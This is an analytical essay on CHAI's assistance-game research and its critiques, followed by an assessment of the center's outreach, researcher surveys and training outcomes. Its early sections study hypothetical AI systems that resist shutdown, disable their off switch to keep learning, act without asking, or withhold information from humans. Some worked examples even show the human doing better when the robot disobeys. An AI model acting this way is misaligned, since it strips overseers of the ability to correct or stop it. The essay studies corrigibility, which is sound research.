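Researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. The off-switch result seemed to show that uncertainty about what people want would make a system corrigible, with no need to design for it separately. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a critique that MIRI supported, showed how a single programming mistake could remove that corrigibility.

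In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 if θ is 0 or −50 if θ is 1, with equal probability. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it counts the −50 as +54. That robot always takes the risky action, whatever the human recommends, because both 2 and 54 are greater than 1. As a result, the human loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than she can make up in the other 95%.

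Adding an off switch does not help. When the human orders the faulty robot to shut down, it compares a reward of 0 for shutting down with 2 or 54 for continuing, and carries on. The robot is uncertain about θ, as CHAI recommends, but not about the formula that uses θ to calculate the reward. The theorems do not apply because they assume that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct.

Carey then tried several repairs. Hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown order makes the game worth 0.9 to the human, but a faulty robot that can avoid the switch will do so. If the designers give the robot a large reward for shutting down, working robots shut down too. If they make it indifferent to being on or off, even a trivial gain from dismantling the switch is enough to make it do so. Carey called for a small, separate shutdown module that engineers could verify and that would work even if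 the rest of the system was badly wrong. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within CHAI's framework, so he was criticizing only the reliance on uncertainty alone.

CHAI accepted the main point. In the 2020 progress report, Russell called the off-switch game a partial solution. He conceded that a machine with a misspecified prior could wrongly come to believe that it knew human preferences perfectly, and could then resist shutdown. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), CHAI's survey of extinction risks from AI, also cites Carey's result. The progress report nonetheless claims that the work had "taken a bite out of" the problem. That is a fair description of the mathematics, but the theorem leaves out the case where people most need an off switch, which is when the designers have made a mistake.

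CHAI also had a more constructive reply, called inverse reward design. The robot treats the reward function its designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted. That evidence is probably reliable in the situations they trained the robot on, but less so elsewhere. Carey's faulty robot would then have some reason to doubt the +54 when it met something unfamiliar, though its designers would have to program that doubt correctly too.

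### The problem of fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI raised a related objection, called the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that defers because it has something to learn will stop deferring once it has learned it. The machine can also anticipate this, so if staying on lets it learn more, it may resist shutdown now in order to finish learning and act on the result.

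Suppose the robot in the earlier example can disable its switch and find out for itself whether the action is good, losing 1 unit of value in the process. That option is worth 6 − 1, or 5, while waiting for a human who errs 15% of the time is worth about 4.6, so the robot disables the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed to this possibility in 2016, noting that in their model the switch was the robot's only source of information about what the human wanted. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise concludes that deference depends on what else the machine can learn from, as well as on how accurate its confidence is.

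In that example, the human is better off because the robot disobeys. The robot becomes dangerous when its way of learning leads it to a mistaken view of what people want, however much evidence it collects. Once it finishes learning, it acts on that view and treats any attempt to stop it as an obstacle.

The 2022 blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reproduced comments in which Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this. Russell replied that the bad outcome requires a prior that assigns zero probability to the truth, such as one in which humans must want the universe full of paperclips and the machine is unsure only about the color. A machine with a broader prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. He argued that even a slightly wrong machine might do well enough, because people who got 99.9% of the value they could have had would probably still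 be far better off than by their own efforts.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating once further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He also expected any learning rule people can write down today to end up far from human values. A perfect rule would remove the need to stop the machine, but he thought this was different from ensuring that people could stop it.

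According to the post, the crux is whether the machine can end up with a model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell's 99.9% figure does not settle this, because it measures error by how well people end up doing, which is the point in dispute. A model could describe what people want almost correctly and still lead to disaster if it left out one thing they badly needed. Russell makes this argument against fixed objectives, and it seems to apply equally to priors.

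Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than a complete list of them, so asking machines to learn is real progress. Under the theorem, instead of specifying the objective correctly, designers have to specify the prior and the model of how people behave correctly. This change is worth making if those are easier to get approximately right, but it gives little protection if designers get them badly wrong. Designers also cannot include every possibility. Carey pointed out that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so any real system will use shortcuts, which can contain mistakes.

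### When the human errs or knows less

The link between what people want and what they do is an especially easy part of the model to get wrong. Researchers usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often and make mistakes at random. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that human errors are systematic. People are swayed by how a choice is worded, fear losses more than they value equal gains, and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. A machine that treats these errors as random may mistake a bias for a preference.

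The machine could try to learn people's biases along with their preferences. But as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, citing Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), behavior alone can't rule out the absurd hypothesis that someone reliably chooses the opposite of what she wants. Somebody has to supply assumptions about human error, and those may be wrong. In the off-switch example with even modest uncertainty, a robot that thinks the human errs 40% of the time will bypass her. If she actually errs 5% of the time, she gets 2.8 when she could have had about 5.5.

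CHAI has responded by studying the problem. The 2020 report describes some error of this kind as "somewhat inevitable" when machines learn from people's physical behavior. It also lists early work with real people, which made progress even though it found them more complex than the simple models. CHAI also does not aim for perfect obedience. A summary in CHAI's *Spotlights* describes work by Smitha Milli and colleagues on making robots obedient, "but not too obedient", because people sometimes give instructions that go against their own preferences.

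A perfectly rational human may not be enough either. Garber and colleagues, a group at CHAI that included Russell, studied what happens when human and machine each know something the other does not. In their example a woman asks an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that suits only one of the two versions, and only it knows which. The payoffs from running the code are as follows, with all four cases equally likely:

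| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the best she can do is say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. She then knows from being asked that it has the newer code, so she can always answer correctly. The best plan therefore requires the assistant to sometimes act without asking her, even though both players want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

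The obvious remedies can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues found games in which giving the human more information does this, and others in which letting the assistant send a few more messages does. Full communication does restore deference. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and get 2 on average. But very capable machines may know much more than they can explain, and that situation is what first made people worry about off switches.

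Withholding information can be optimal too. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) proved that an assistant that fully shares the human's goals sometimes has to limit what the human sees. It may do so to signal something it knows or to learn her preferences from how she reacts. If she makes more mistakes when she has all the facts, it may also hide some of them to make her decision easier.

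Some of this is less alarming than it sounds. Emmons and colleagues also proved that there is always a best solution in which the assistant's strategy as a whole hides nothing, though the human may need to follow an unnatural code to make it work. The assistant no longer has a reason to probe her preferences if she can simply state them. If she knows the assistant's strategy, she can still judge accurately how likely things are, even when she sees less. But an ordinary user will rarely know that strategy and may be unable to tell a helpful omission from a harmful one.

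In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether systems that each defer to humans when alone will still defer when they interact. They may not, because if two rivals each expect the other to act without asking, each puts itself at a disadvantage by waiting for human approval.

### What if there is no fixed preference to learn?

In the formal game, the person's preferences, θ, never change. A machine built on this assumption must treat any change in her behavior as evidence about what she wanted all along. If its recommendations have gradually changed her tastes, it will treat her new choices as confirmation that those recommendations were right. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction, so testing whether a system satisfies those preferences can't distinguish one that respects people from one that shapes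 what they want. Russell himself makes a similar complaint about social media.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) takes the objection further. An assistance game assumes that a person has a utility function, a single scale that ranks everything she cares about, and lets the machine be unsure only about which one. If she has none, more data will only make the machine more confident about something that doesn't exist.

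Part of this seems fixable within the theory. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends the assistance game to people who cannot rank some pairs of options, and CHAI has studied people who are unsure of their own preferences. By 2020 it had also extended a classic theorem on combining people's preferences to cases where they hold different beliefs about the world. Combining the preferences of people who want incompatible things is harder, and the original game does not cover it because it has only one human.

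Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, one of whom was at Berkeley, would instead have a general-purpose assistant meet the standards of a good assistant. The people it affects would negotiate and agree on these standards, much as a profession has standards that do not depend on each client's wishes. The machine would not have to find one true θ for each person, but people would still have to agree on the standards, and the machine would still have to interpret them correctly. An off switch would remain useful in either case.

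There are also ways to make a machine accept an off switch other than making it uncertain about people's preferences. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which reproduces the off-switch game as a special case, the machine chooses at each step whether to act alone or ask, but its reason to ask comes from the rewards it has learned. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they gain nothing by avoiding shutdown. *The Veto Variable* points out that this proposal would work without any uncertainty about the objective.

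## How was the AI research community to be persuaded?

CHAI set out to persuade mainstream researchers because a solution is irrelevant if people ignore it. In the 2020 report, Russell wrote that the new model had to become their normal approach rather than stay within "a relatively small and cloistered AI safety community".

CHAI asked researchers to accept both the danger of fixed objectives and CHAI's proposed remedy. Someone can accept the danger but doubt the remedy, as Yudkowsky did. Most of the evidence about researchers' opinions concerns only the danger.

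### Papers at mainstream conferences

CHAI aimed most of its papers at the most selective conferences in AI, machine learning and robotics. The first assistance-game paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2016, and the off-switch paper at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence a year later. Most reviewers at these conferences have no stake in AI safety, so their approval is more convincing to other researchers. Universities also look for papers from these conferences when they hire, which makes AI safety a less risky choice for a young researcher.

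CHAI sometimes wrote up the same result for two audiences. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student there, had worked on inferring people's preferences from how they have left the world. For example, if a vase is still standing in a busy room, people have probably taken care not to knock it over. Shah wrote two blog posts about the work, one for the blog of Berkeley's general AI laboratory and a more detailed one for the Alignment Forum, a site for safety researchers.

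Other papers gave reasons to doubt existing systems. In 2020 CHAI researchers showed that programs trained by reinforcement learning could pass the usual tests and still fail badly against an opponent trained to exploit them. By 2023 CHAI researchers had also beaten superhuman Go programs, using what Russell called a silly strategy that no human would fall for. These results are good evidence that impressive systems can have serious hidden flaws, but they do not show that systems built on the new model would have fewer.

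The mainstream route also led to work with little bearing on existential risk, a drawback Larks pointed out. At NeurIPS in 2018, CHAI's Anca Dragan hosted a workshop on machine learning and transportation that drew over 150 experts, about three times as many people as CHAI's own workshop that year. They discussed topics such as coordination between vehicles and people, which did not require any view on extinction.

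Russell believed that the papers had helped make AI safety respectable. He also claimed that the work on assistance games had made alignment easier to discuss in technical terms. Carey's criticism offers some support for this, because he could point to the exact assumption he thought was wrong. Russell also cited the hundreds of talks that CHAI's senior researchers had given, including keynotes at the main AI conferences, as a sign that the community "is hearing the message". But Russell was eminent before CHAI existed, and organizers can invite speakers without agreeing with them.

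### The book and the textbook

Russell wrote *Human Compatible* (2019) for general readers, policymakers and AI researchers. One main goal was to raise public understanding of AI risk without sensationalism. The other was to place safety research at the center of AI's intellectual tradition and begin converting the AI community to a new way of thinking.

Russell had reason to stress that tradition, because some people saw concern about AI as hostility to it. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Dewey (2016) noted that critics had called their research agenda "anti-AI", and replied that AI's effects on society grow with its capabilities and that AI researchers have a duty to make those effects good. Presented this way, safety is part of doing AI well, and researchers can work on it without opposing the field.

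As evidence on the second goal, Russell offered praise from three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and from the psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman. Judea Pearl wrote that the book had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns", a striking statement from a leading AI researcher. But he and Yoshua Bengio praised only the book's account of the problem. Andrew Yao and Kahneman also mentioned the solution, and Yao thought it had opened a new direction for research. Endorsements are a poor sample of opinion, though, because they leave out people who disliked the book.

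The book seems to have spread more easily outside computer science. Russell listed two university symposia on it, one organized by sociologists and one planned by an ethics institute, and a special session at a political science conference. It may also have been hard for one book to suit three audiences. The encyclopedia entry on *Human Compatible* quotes a reviewer for *The Times*, James McConnachie, who found the technical parts too difficult and the philosophical parts too easy.

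CHAI had a more unusual advantage in Russell's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, written with Peter Norvig. Almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries used it. The fourth edition, published in 2020, describes the risks of the standard model, the principles of the new one and most of the technical material from CHAI's main papers. Most researchers already have views about their subject when they read a conference paper, but a student who uses the textbook may learn about uncertain objectives as an ordinary part of AI, alongside search and planning.

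Russell overstated the effect when he wrote that this "ensures" that present and future students understand the importance of reducing AI's risks. The book has 1,133 pages, so a lecturer can easily leave out the parts about risk. The survey he cited for the book's popularity dates from 2016, so it measured the reach of earlier editions. No known study has tested whether students who used the new edition think differently about safety.

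### Building a community

Beyond its papers and books, CHAI had four goals for its work with other researchers:

- **Values-based community building:** connecting people who were beginning to share CHAI's moral concerns, and keeping them motivated.
- **Intellectual recruitment:** attracting serious interest in safety, both within AI and in other disciplines, and holding on to it.
- **Legitimacy building:** being open about wanting to reduce risk, so that others could more easily publish papers and apply for money on the subject.
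- **Engagement with other large risks to society:** bringing in new ideas and strengthening a shared commitment to humanity.

The annual workshop served mainly the first two. Attendance rose from 30 people in 2017 to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when the pandemic moved it online. More than 200 people attended in 2023. For the June 2026 workshop, CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) reports about 250 invitations.

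These numbers show that CHAI's network grew, but they are weak evidence that it was persuading the field. In the early years CHAI chose the guests carefully from past participants' recommendations, adding some newcomers each time. Attendance depended partly on how many people CHAI invited, and probably few of them were skeptics. By 2026 it was looking more widely for contributors, and *chai 2026 workshop open call for posters* invited anyone to submit relevant research.

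A little over half of the 2020 participants said they had made significant changes to their work because of the workshop. That would be an impressive result for a short online meeting, but the figure is self-reported, and Russell did not say how many people had answered or what counted as significant. The guests were already interested, so some might have changed their work anyway. The changes could also have been toward any part of AI safety, including parts unrelated to assistance games.

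By 2023 the workshop's program was much broader than the new model. It covered eight subjects, including the alignment of large language models, AI governance and explainability. The subject closest to CHAI's original idea was "human value learning". Russell described the feedback as enthusiastic but gave no figures. His report is dated two weeks before the workshop, so CHAI must have added the passage about feedback later.

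CHAI also looked for allies in fields that already prove properties of engineered systems. In October 2022 it held its first government-funded workshop, with money from the US National Science Foundation, to plan research on provably safe and beneficial AI. The 51 participants included specialists in control theory, safety engineering and formal methods (mathematical techniques for checking that a system meets its specification).

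Other organizations were soon drawing larger crowds. In *AI in 2025*, Adam Gleave reported that over 300 people attended an alignment workshop held just before NeurIPS in December 2025 by FAR.AI, a safety research group. Gleave studied at CHAI, so the center may deserve some indirect credit, but he described an explosion of interest in alignment since the workshop series began in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

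For people who could not attend workshops, Shah started the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly summary of new safety research. By 2020 it had a team of 12, editions in English and Mandarin, and more than 1,700 email subscribers, and it had summarized almost 1,500 technical papers. But its readers had chosen to subscribe or read it on two websites popular with people already worried about AI. Even if every subscriber had been an AI researcher, they would have been a small part of the field. A survey team later found addresses for roughly 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading venues.

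The last part of the plan was to encourage similar centers elsewhere, mostly by staying in touch with sympathetic professors. The most concrete effort in 2020 was at the University of Toronto. Four academics there who had attended that year's workshop were preparing a proposal for an institute on AI safety and governance, and hoped for $12 million to $24 million in funding. Stanford already had a safety center, co-directed by Dorsa Sadigh, who had worked with CHAI as a student. Russell named interested professors at Princeton and MIT, but no planned centers.

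### Did researchers change their minds?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly asked machine-learning researchers about a statement of the problem that Russell wrote in 2014, two years before CHAI opened. Russell says the main concern with highly advanced AI is its ability to make decisions that serve its goal well. He says that goal may not match human values, and that a capable system will try to stay on and gather resources to achieve it.

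He also gave a more mathematical reason for concern. When a system optimizes something that depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values. In Russell's words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, a self-driving car told only to reach the airport quickly would give no weight to comfort or other people's safety, and might give up a lot of both to save a few seconds.

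AI Impacts asked whether this argument pointed at an important problem, how valuable it was to work on today compared with other problems in AI, and how hard it was. It separately asked whether society should give AI safety research more priority.

| Share of researchers who said | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is at least moderately important | about two thirds | 82% | 86% |
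| It is at least as valuable to work on as other AI problems | about a third | 60% | 70% |
| Society should prioritize AI safety research more | 49% | 69% | 70% |

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) invited researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning. In 2022, 738 people responded, 17% of those invited. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered six venues, and 2,778 people responded, 15% of those invited. Of those respondents, 1,322 answered the question about the importance of Russell's problem.

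The low response rates matter less if the people who replied were typical. In *FAQ*, a defense of the surveys she led, Grace (2025) pointed out that the 2023 invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Safety enthusiasts are therefore unlikely to have produced the results by themselves, though they may still have been more willing to respond.

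Some researchers objected to the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, who took part in 2023 and later regretted it, complained that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. His complaint applies less to the question about Russell's problem, because the passage describes a mechanism. But before answering, respondents read several claims together, attributed to a well-known researcher and with no counterargument, so the shares probably overstate how many would have raised the problem unprompted. The trend is more reliable because the wording stayed the same.

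Even in 2023, when 54% of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, only 31% thought it more valuable to work on than other problems. The difference is partly due to the questions, since someone can call many problems very important but can't rate them all above average. In addition, 57% thought the problem harder than others, and a researcher may reasonably prefer a less important problem that they expect to solve. CHAI needed people to change what they worked on, so the 31% is more relevant to its plan than the 86%.

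### How much credit belongs to CHAI?

Most of the change in opinion came between 2016 and the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. CHAI published its founding papers, Russell's book and the new edition of the textbook in those years, so the timing is consistent with its work having helped persuade researchers, as it hoped. Opinion may also have changed because AI systems became much more capable and many other people were making similar arguments.

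The surveys also sampled mostly different researchers, so the field's views may have changed because existing researchers changed their minds or because newcomers had different views. In 2022 AI Impacts invited earlier respondents back as a "matched panel", which could help distinguish these explanations, but its published summary does not report their results separately.

After ChatGPT's release, researchers' forecasts changed more clearly than their priorities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that the release significantly affected experts' perception of AI progress. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that researchers in 2022 gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2060, and that by 2023 this date had moved to 2047. The share who wanted safety to have more priority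 rose by one percentage point. The share who called Russell's problem one of the most important in the field fell from 21% to 13%, although more researchers thought it at least moderately important.

None of this can isolate CHAI's effect, which would require a survey comparing similar researchers who had and had not come across the center's work. The passage also does not cover machines that are uncertain about human preferences, so even unanimous agreement with it would not show that researchers accepted the new model.

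Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that its results were coming soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still cites the 2023 survey for AI researchers' views.

### Why some researchers were not persuaded

Long interviews explain why people rejected the argument, which the surveys do not. *analyze transcripts* covers interviews held in February and March 2022 with 97 machine-learning researchers, almost all chosen from submissions to two leading conferences. The interviewer suggested that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point 55 people called the argument valid, while 40 never did. The counts are rough, because one person classified most of the answers and nobody checked them all.

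Some who disagreed expected testing to catch dangerous behavior before release. CHAI's Go result is a good reply, since programs that had beaten the best human players still had a simple weakness. Others thought designers would not choose objectives that caused the problem. Russell would presumably answer that social media companies had already chosen such objectives. A third group said that alignment did not need to be perfect, and Russell partly agreed, as his later exchange with Yudkowsky showed.

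Researchers' specialties may also have affected how convincing they found the argument. Roughly 30% of the approximately 20 who worked on reinforcement learning never called it valid, compared with nearly 60% of the approximately 12 who worked on language. People who write reward functions may have seen programs exploit them, while a language researcher in early 2022 had less reason to think of a model as pursuing a goal. With numbers this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

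Reviewers of *Human Compatible* raised a more basic objection, about what intelligence is. In *Nature* in October 2019, David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, called the book "a major stride in AI studies" and praised its attention to ethics, but thought it neglected the good that AI was already doing. He also found its account of intelligence inconsistent and did not believe that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. He saw little intelligence in one of Russell's examples, a household robot that cooks the family cat to feed a hungry child. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also criticized the book in the *New York Times* that month.

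Russell is not known to have replied to Leslie directly, but his 2014 passage contains part of an answer. If intelligence means choosing actions that serve a given goal, a robot can be intelligent and still cook the cat. Leslie rejected this definition as too narrow. He had a point about the example, since a robot able to run a household would probably know that families love their pets. But someone can understand what people want without trying to give it to them, as a skilled fraudster does. Russell's argument still holds if the same is true of machines, whether or not anyone calls them intelligent.

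Persuading researchers of the problem may not have been enough to change their work. The interviewer asked 55 people about working on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of them said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Others had different skills and priorities, or wanted to see examples in current systems. Among the 50 who answered both questions, those who had accepted the argument were about as likely to be interested as those who had not.

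Of the participants followed up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% had done anything new at work because of it. Established researchers have projects, students and reputations tied to their current subjects. It may be easier to reach people before they have chosen a subject.

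## What was training researchers meant to achieve, and did it?

Because students are still choosing what to work on, CHAI and its supporters expected training to bring some into AI safety who would not otherwise have entered the field. They also expected graduates to take the center's ideas to other universities and to companies.

Bringing people into AI safety and spreading CHAI's new model can happen separately. A graduate who tests language models for dangerous abilities adds to the field without spreading the model, and a robotics professor can teach assistance games to students who never think about extinction. Open Philanthropy cared most about bringing people into the field. CHAI also needed its ideas to spread, because people outside Berkeley had to help turn the model into working technology.

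### How CHAI trained people

In the 2020 report, Russell listed four kinds of formal training, open to undergraduates and interns as well as PhD students. They were advice from faculty and senior students, two weekly seminars (one technical and one interdisciplinary), graduate courses, and practice in choosing and mentoring interns.

Russell and Dragan taught the first course, on human-compatible AI, in spring 2016. In fall 2018 Russell and Andrew Critch, a CHAI research scientist, taught one on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Russell taught the third in spring 2020 with two philosophers and an economist, and it was mainly about making decisions on behalf of many people. The courses also helped recruit students, and Russell named three who had become interested in CHAI's work partly through them. Graduate students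 who helped run the courses said that doing so had improved their understanding of the field.

According to Russell, the graduate students thought the informal side mattered even more. They mentored one another, felt free to do research for moral reasons, and worked alongside the faculty and students of the Berkeley AI Research Lab. This kept safety students in daily contact with people building ordinary AI systems, which probably also made it easier for them to drift into that work.

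Internships were shorter and reached more people. Founders Pledge put the number at about seven a year, some of them students and others in technical jobs who wanted to move into AI safety. In September 2026 CHAI listed 60 former interns and 13 current ones, with one person in both groups. That also averages about seven a year over the ten years since the first group in 2017. According to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, a listing on an effective altruism website, internships for 2026 lasted 12 to 16 weeks and paid in-person interns $5,000 a month, and most projects led to a workshop paper with the intern as first author. By April 2024 CHAI (2024) was also recruiting policy interns to work on turning policy goals into technical requirements and technical concerns into policy.

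The PhD program does not seem to have grown. CHAI had roughly 25 PhD students in 2020, including a record six who started that fall, and Russell planned a modest expansion. The 2026 page lists 20. Of these, three started in 2021, four in 2022, two in 2023, three in 2024 and one in 2025. Most students who started in those years would still be there, so fewer people probably joined, unless the page is missing some.

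This is surprising, since Open Philanthropy renewed its funding in 2021 partly to expand student training. But it fits the earlier evidence that something other than money limited CHAI, since a professor can advise only so many students.

### Where the graduates went

In 2020, Russell cited four people as evidence that the training was working. He said they were well placed to make substantial contributions to AI alignment, which is a broader test than whether they would use the new model.

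Dorsa Sadigh came to CHAI from another Berkeley lab, through a project with Dragan, and became a professor at Stanford. Russell counted 33 of her 44 papers since July 2016 as directly related to CHAI's goals. Many of them are about inferring what people want in settings much like assistance games, such as assistive robotics. But he counted generously, and one of his examples is a paper on reducing congestion on roads that human drivers share with autonomous cars, which he considered relevant because it involves many people and many AI systems.

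Jaime Fisac, who became a professor at Princeton, worked on assistance games in which the human deliberately teaches the robot. By Russell's count, 12 of Fisac's 21 papers were related to CHAI's goals, and most of the others were about older ideas of safe AI.

MIT hired Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author on the first assistance-game and off-switch papers, as a professor. As far as Russell knew, no major university had previously hired a professor whose job talk was about the risks of misaligned AI and the new model. If so, this is the best example of a graduate taking CHAI's ideas to another university. MIT's computer scientists evidently thought the argument was serious research, whether or not they agreed with it.

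The fourth was Rohin Shah, who joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

Later reports listed more people, not all of whom were CHAI students in the usual sense. In 2022 Russell wrote that six students had finished their PhDs and accepted jobs. The one who went to Oregon State University was Karthika Mohan, but she had earned her PhD at UCLA, and CHAI (2021) had described her as a postdoctoral scholar. Another of the six had written a thesis on learning and planning and went to Cruise, a self-driving car company. In 2023 Russell listed four recent graduates, including Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, and Michael Dennis, who joined DeepMind.

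The table shows where some of the best-known alumni work and how their work relates to assistance games. It relies mostly on CHAI's 2026 page, where some profiles are several years old, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Person | Position | Main subject | Relation to assistance games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | Professor, Stanford | Robots that adapt to people | Close |
| Jaime Fisac | Professor, Princeton | Robots that are safe around people | Close |
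| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Professor, MIT | AI alignment | Helped invent them, but also supervises other safety work |
| Rohin Shah | Safety team lead, Google DeepMind | Safety of advanced AI | Other safety methods |
| Alex Turner | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Alignment | Other safety methods |
| Michael Dennis | Researcher, Google DeepMind | Automatically generated training environments | Neither, for the most part |
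| Sam Toyer | Technical staff, OpenAI | Model safety | Other safety methods |
| Smitha Milli | Research scientist, Meta | Social effects of recommender systems | Other methods for reducing harm |
| Adam Gleave | Founder, FAR.AI | Robustness and reward learning | Other safety methods |
| Dan Hendrycks | Director, Center for AI Safety | Robustness and measurement | Other safety methods |
| Lawrence Chan | Technical staff, METR | Evaluation of language models | Other safety methods |
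| Daniel Filan | Research manager, MATS | Support for safety researchers | Other safety work |

CHAI's page lists 22 alumni, including former staff and postdocs. Five are professors, five work at AI safety nonprofits, and seven work at Google, OpenAI or Meta. Two are studying for PhDs elsewhere, and the other three don't fit any of these groups. Three of the seven at the companies are on teams whose names or descriptions refer to safety or alignment. So at least eight of the 22 work mainly on AI safety, not counting any of the professors.

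That is a good result for a center of this size if the aim was to supply the field with researchers. It is much weaker evidence that CHAI's ideas have spread. None of the profiles of the seven people at Google, OpenAI or Meta describes current work on assistance games, though Toyer's mentions an interest in agents that infer their owners' preferences. Only three of CHAI's own 20 current PhD students mention assistance games in their profiles.

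The professors could still have a larger effect through their own students. Stephen Casper, a former CHAI intern, went on to a PhD under Hadfield-Menell at MIT, and ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* describes his research as emphasizing interpretability, robustness and auditing. Sadigh supervised the Stanford PhD of Erdem Biyik, who then became a postdoc at CHAI and later a professor at the University of Southern California. Hadfield-Menell supervised Julian Yocum at MIT before Yocum went to CHAI for an internship and then a PhD.

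This is how academic fields normally produce new researchers. It also means the same people move among a few connected labs, so counting every internship, PhD and postdoc as a separate success would count some people two or three times.

### Would they have worked on AI safety anyway?

All four people in the 2020 report started their PhDs at Berkeley before CHAI opened: Sadigh in 2012, Fisac and Hadfield-Menell in 2013, and Shah in 2014. The center cannot have attracted them to Berkeley, though it may have changed what they worked on.

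Shah was studying programming languages when he switched to AI safety in 2017. According to his CHAI profile, he joined in his fourth year, after he became convinced that building safe AI was important. CHAI gave him advisers and colleagues to work with, which may have been almost as valuable as persuading him to care about the problem would have been, since a student in another field cannot easily change subject alone.

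Fisac's interest began with Russell's spring 2016 course. The course clearly changed his direction, but the center didn't open until August. CHAI also wrote in an early profile of Hadfield-Menell that his research had "taken a turn" toward AI safety at Berkeley. He had been there for three years by then, and the first assistance-game paper came out before the center opened. Russell and Dragan evidently influenced both students, but a donor to CHAI needs to know what the center added to its professors' existing work.

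Many interns had also decided to work on AI safety before they arrived. Charlie Griffin had started Oxford's AI safety student group, Thomas Woodside had helped run reading groups on the subject at Yale, and Sergei Volodin had co-founded a safety group in Lausanne. Others had worked on subjects further from safety. Edmund Mills had a PhD in materials science, on fuel cells, and Toyer, later a CHAI PhD student, had worked as an undergraduate on estimating human poses from video. CHAI seems more likely to have brought these interns into the field, but their profiles do not include their reasons for changing subject.

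Russell's most direct evidence about recruitment was that more applicants to the Berkeley AI Research Lab were mentioning CHAI in their statements. He gave no figures, and several CHAI professors sat on the admissions committee that noticed the increase. Applicants also have a reason to name groups they hope to join. Even if the increase was real, it may only show that people already interested in safety preferred Berkeley to other universities.

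Selection also makes it hard to judge how much CHAI's training helped. CHAI sought interns with technical excellence who wished to "transition to provably beneficial AI research", and candidates had to pass an initial review, a programming test and interviews with mentors, according to the undated call *chai internship applications are open due nov 13*. People who pass all of these are likely to do well wherever they go. Founders Pledge cited jobs at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and DeepMind as a sign of CHAI's success, but a leading AI laboratory would probably have sent some graduates to such places without CHAI.

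The selection process would also allow a fairer comparison. Interns receive offers only if a particular mentor wants to work with them, so some candidates who pass the programming test must miss out because the right mentor has no room. CHAI could compare how many of these candidates and how many interns were working in AI safety five years later. Its progress reports contain no such comparison, and Founders Pledge did not make one either.

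The internships could be worthwhile even if most interns would have entered the field anyway. At $5,000 a month, each intern's pay comes to between about $14,000 and $18,500. If only one intern in ten worked on AI safety because of CHAI, the pay for each additional researcher would be $140,000 to $185,000. That excludes the mentors' time, which may be worth more than the interns' pay, but also any benefit to the other nine, who may start sooner or do better work. Open Philanthropy wanted this benefit as well as new entrants.

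The value of training PhD students is harder to assess because each takes up years of a professor's time. CHAI probably made the most difference in its first few years, when a student who wanted to write a thesis on the risks of advanced AI had few places to go. By 2026, such a student could apply to work with Hadfield-Menell at MIT, for example. If CHAI's training has succeeded, one more place at CHAI should matter less now than in 2017.

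### What happens when graduates join AI companies?

In a 2023 report, Russell wrote that ChatGPT had set off a "competitive sprint" to build ever more capable language models. The same report lists Dennis's job at DeepMind among the year's achievements. A graduate who joins a company like DeepMind may make its systems safer or may only help it compete.

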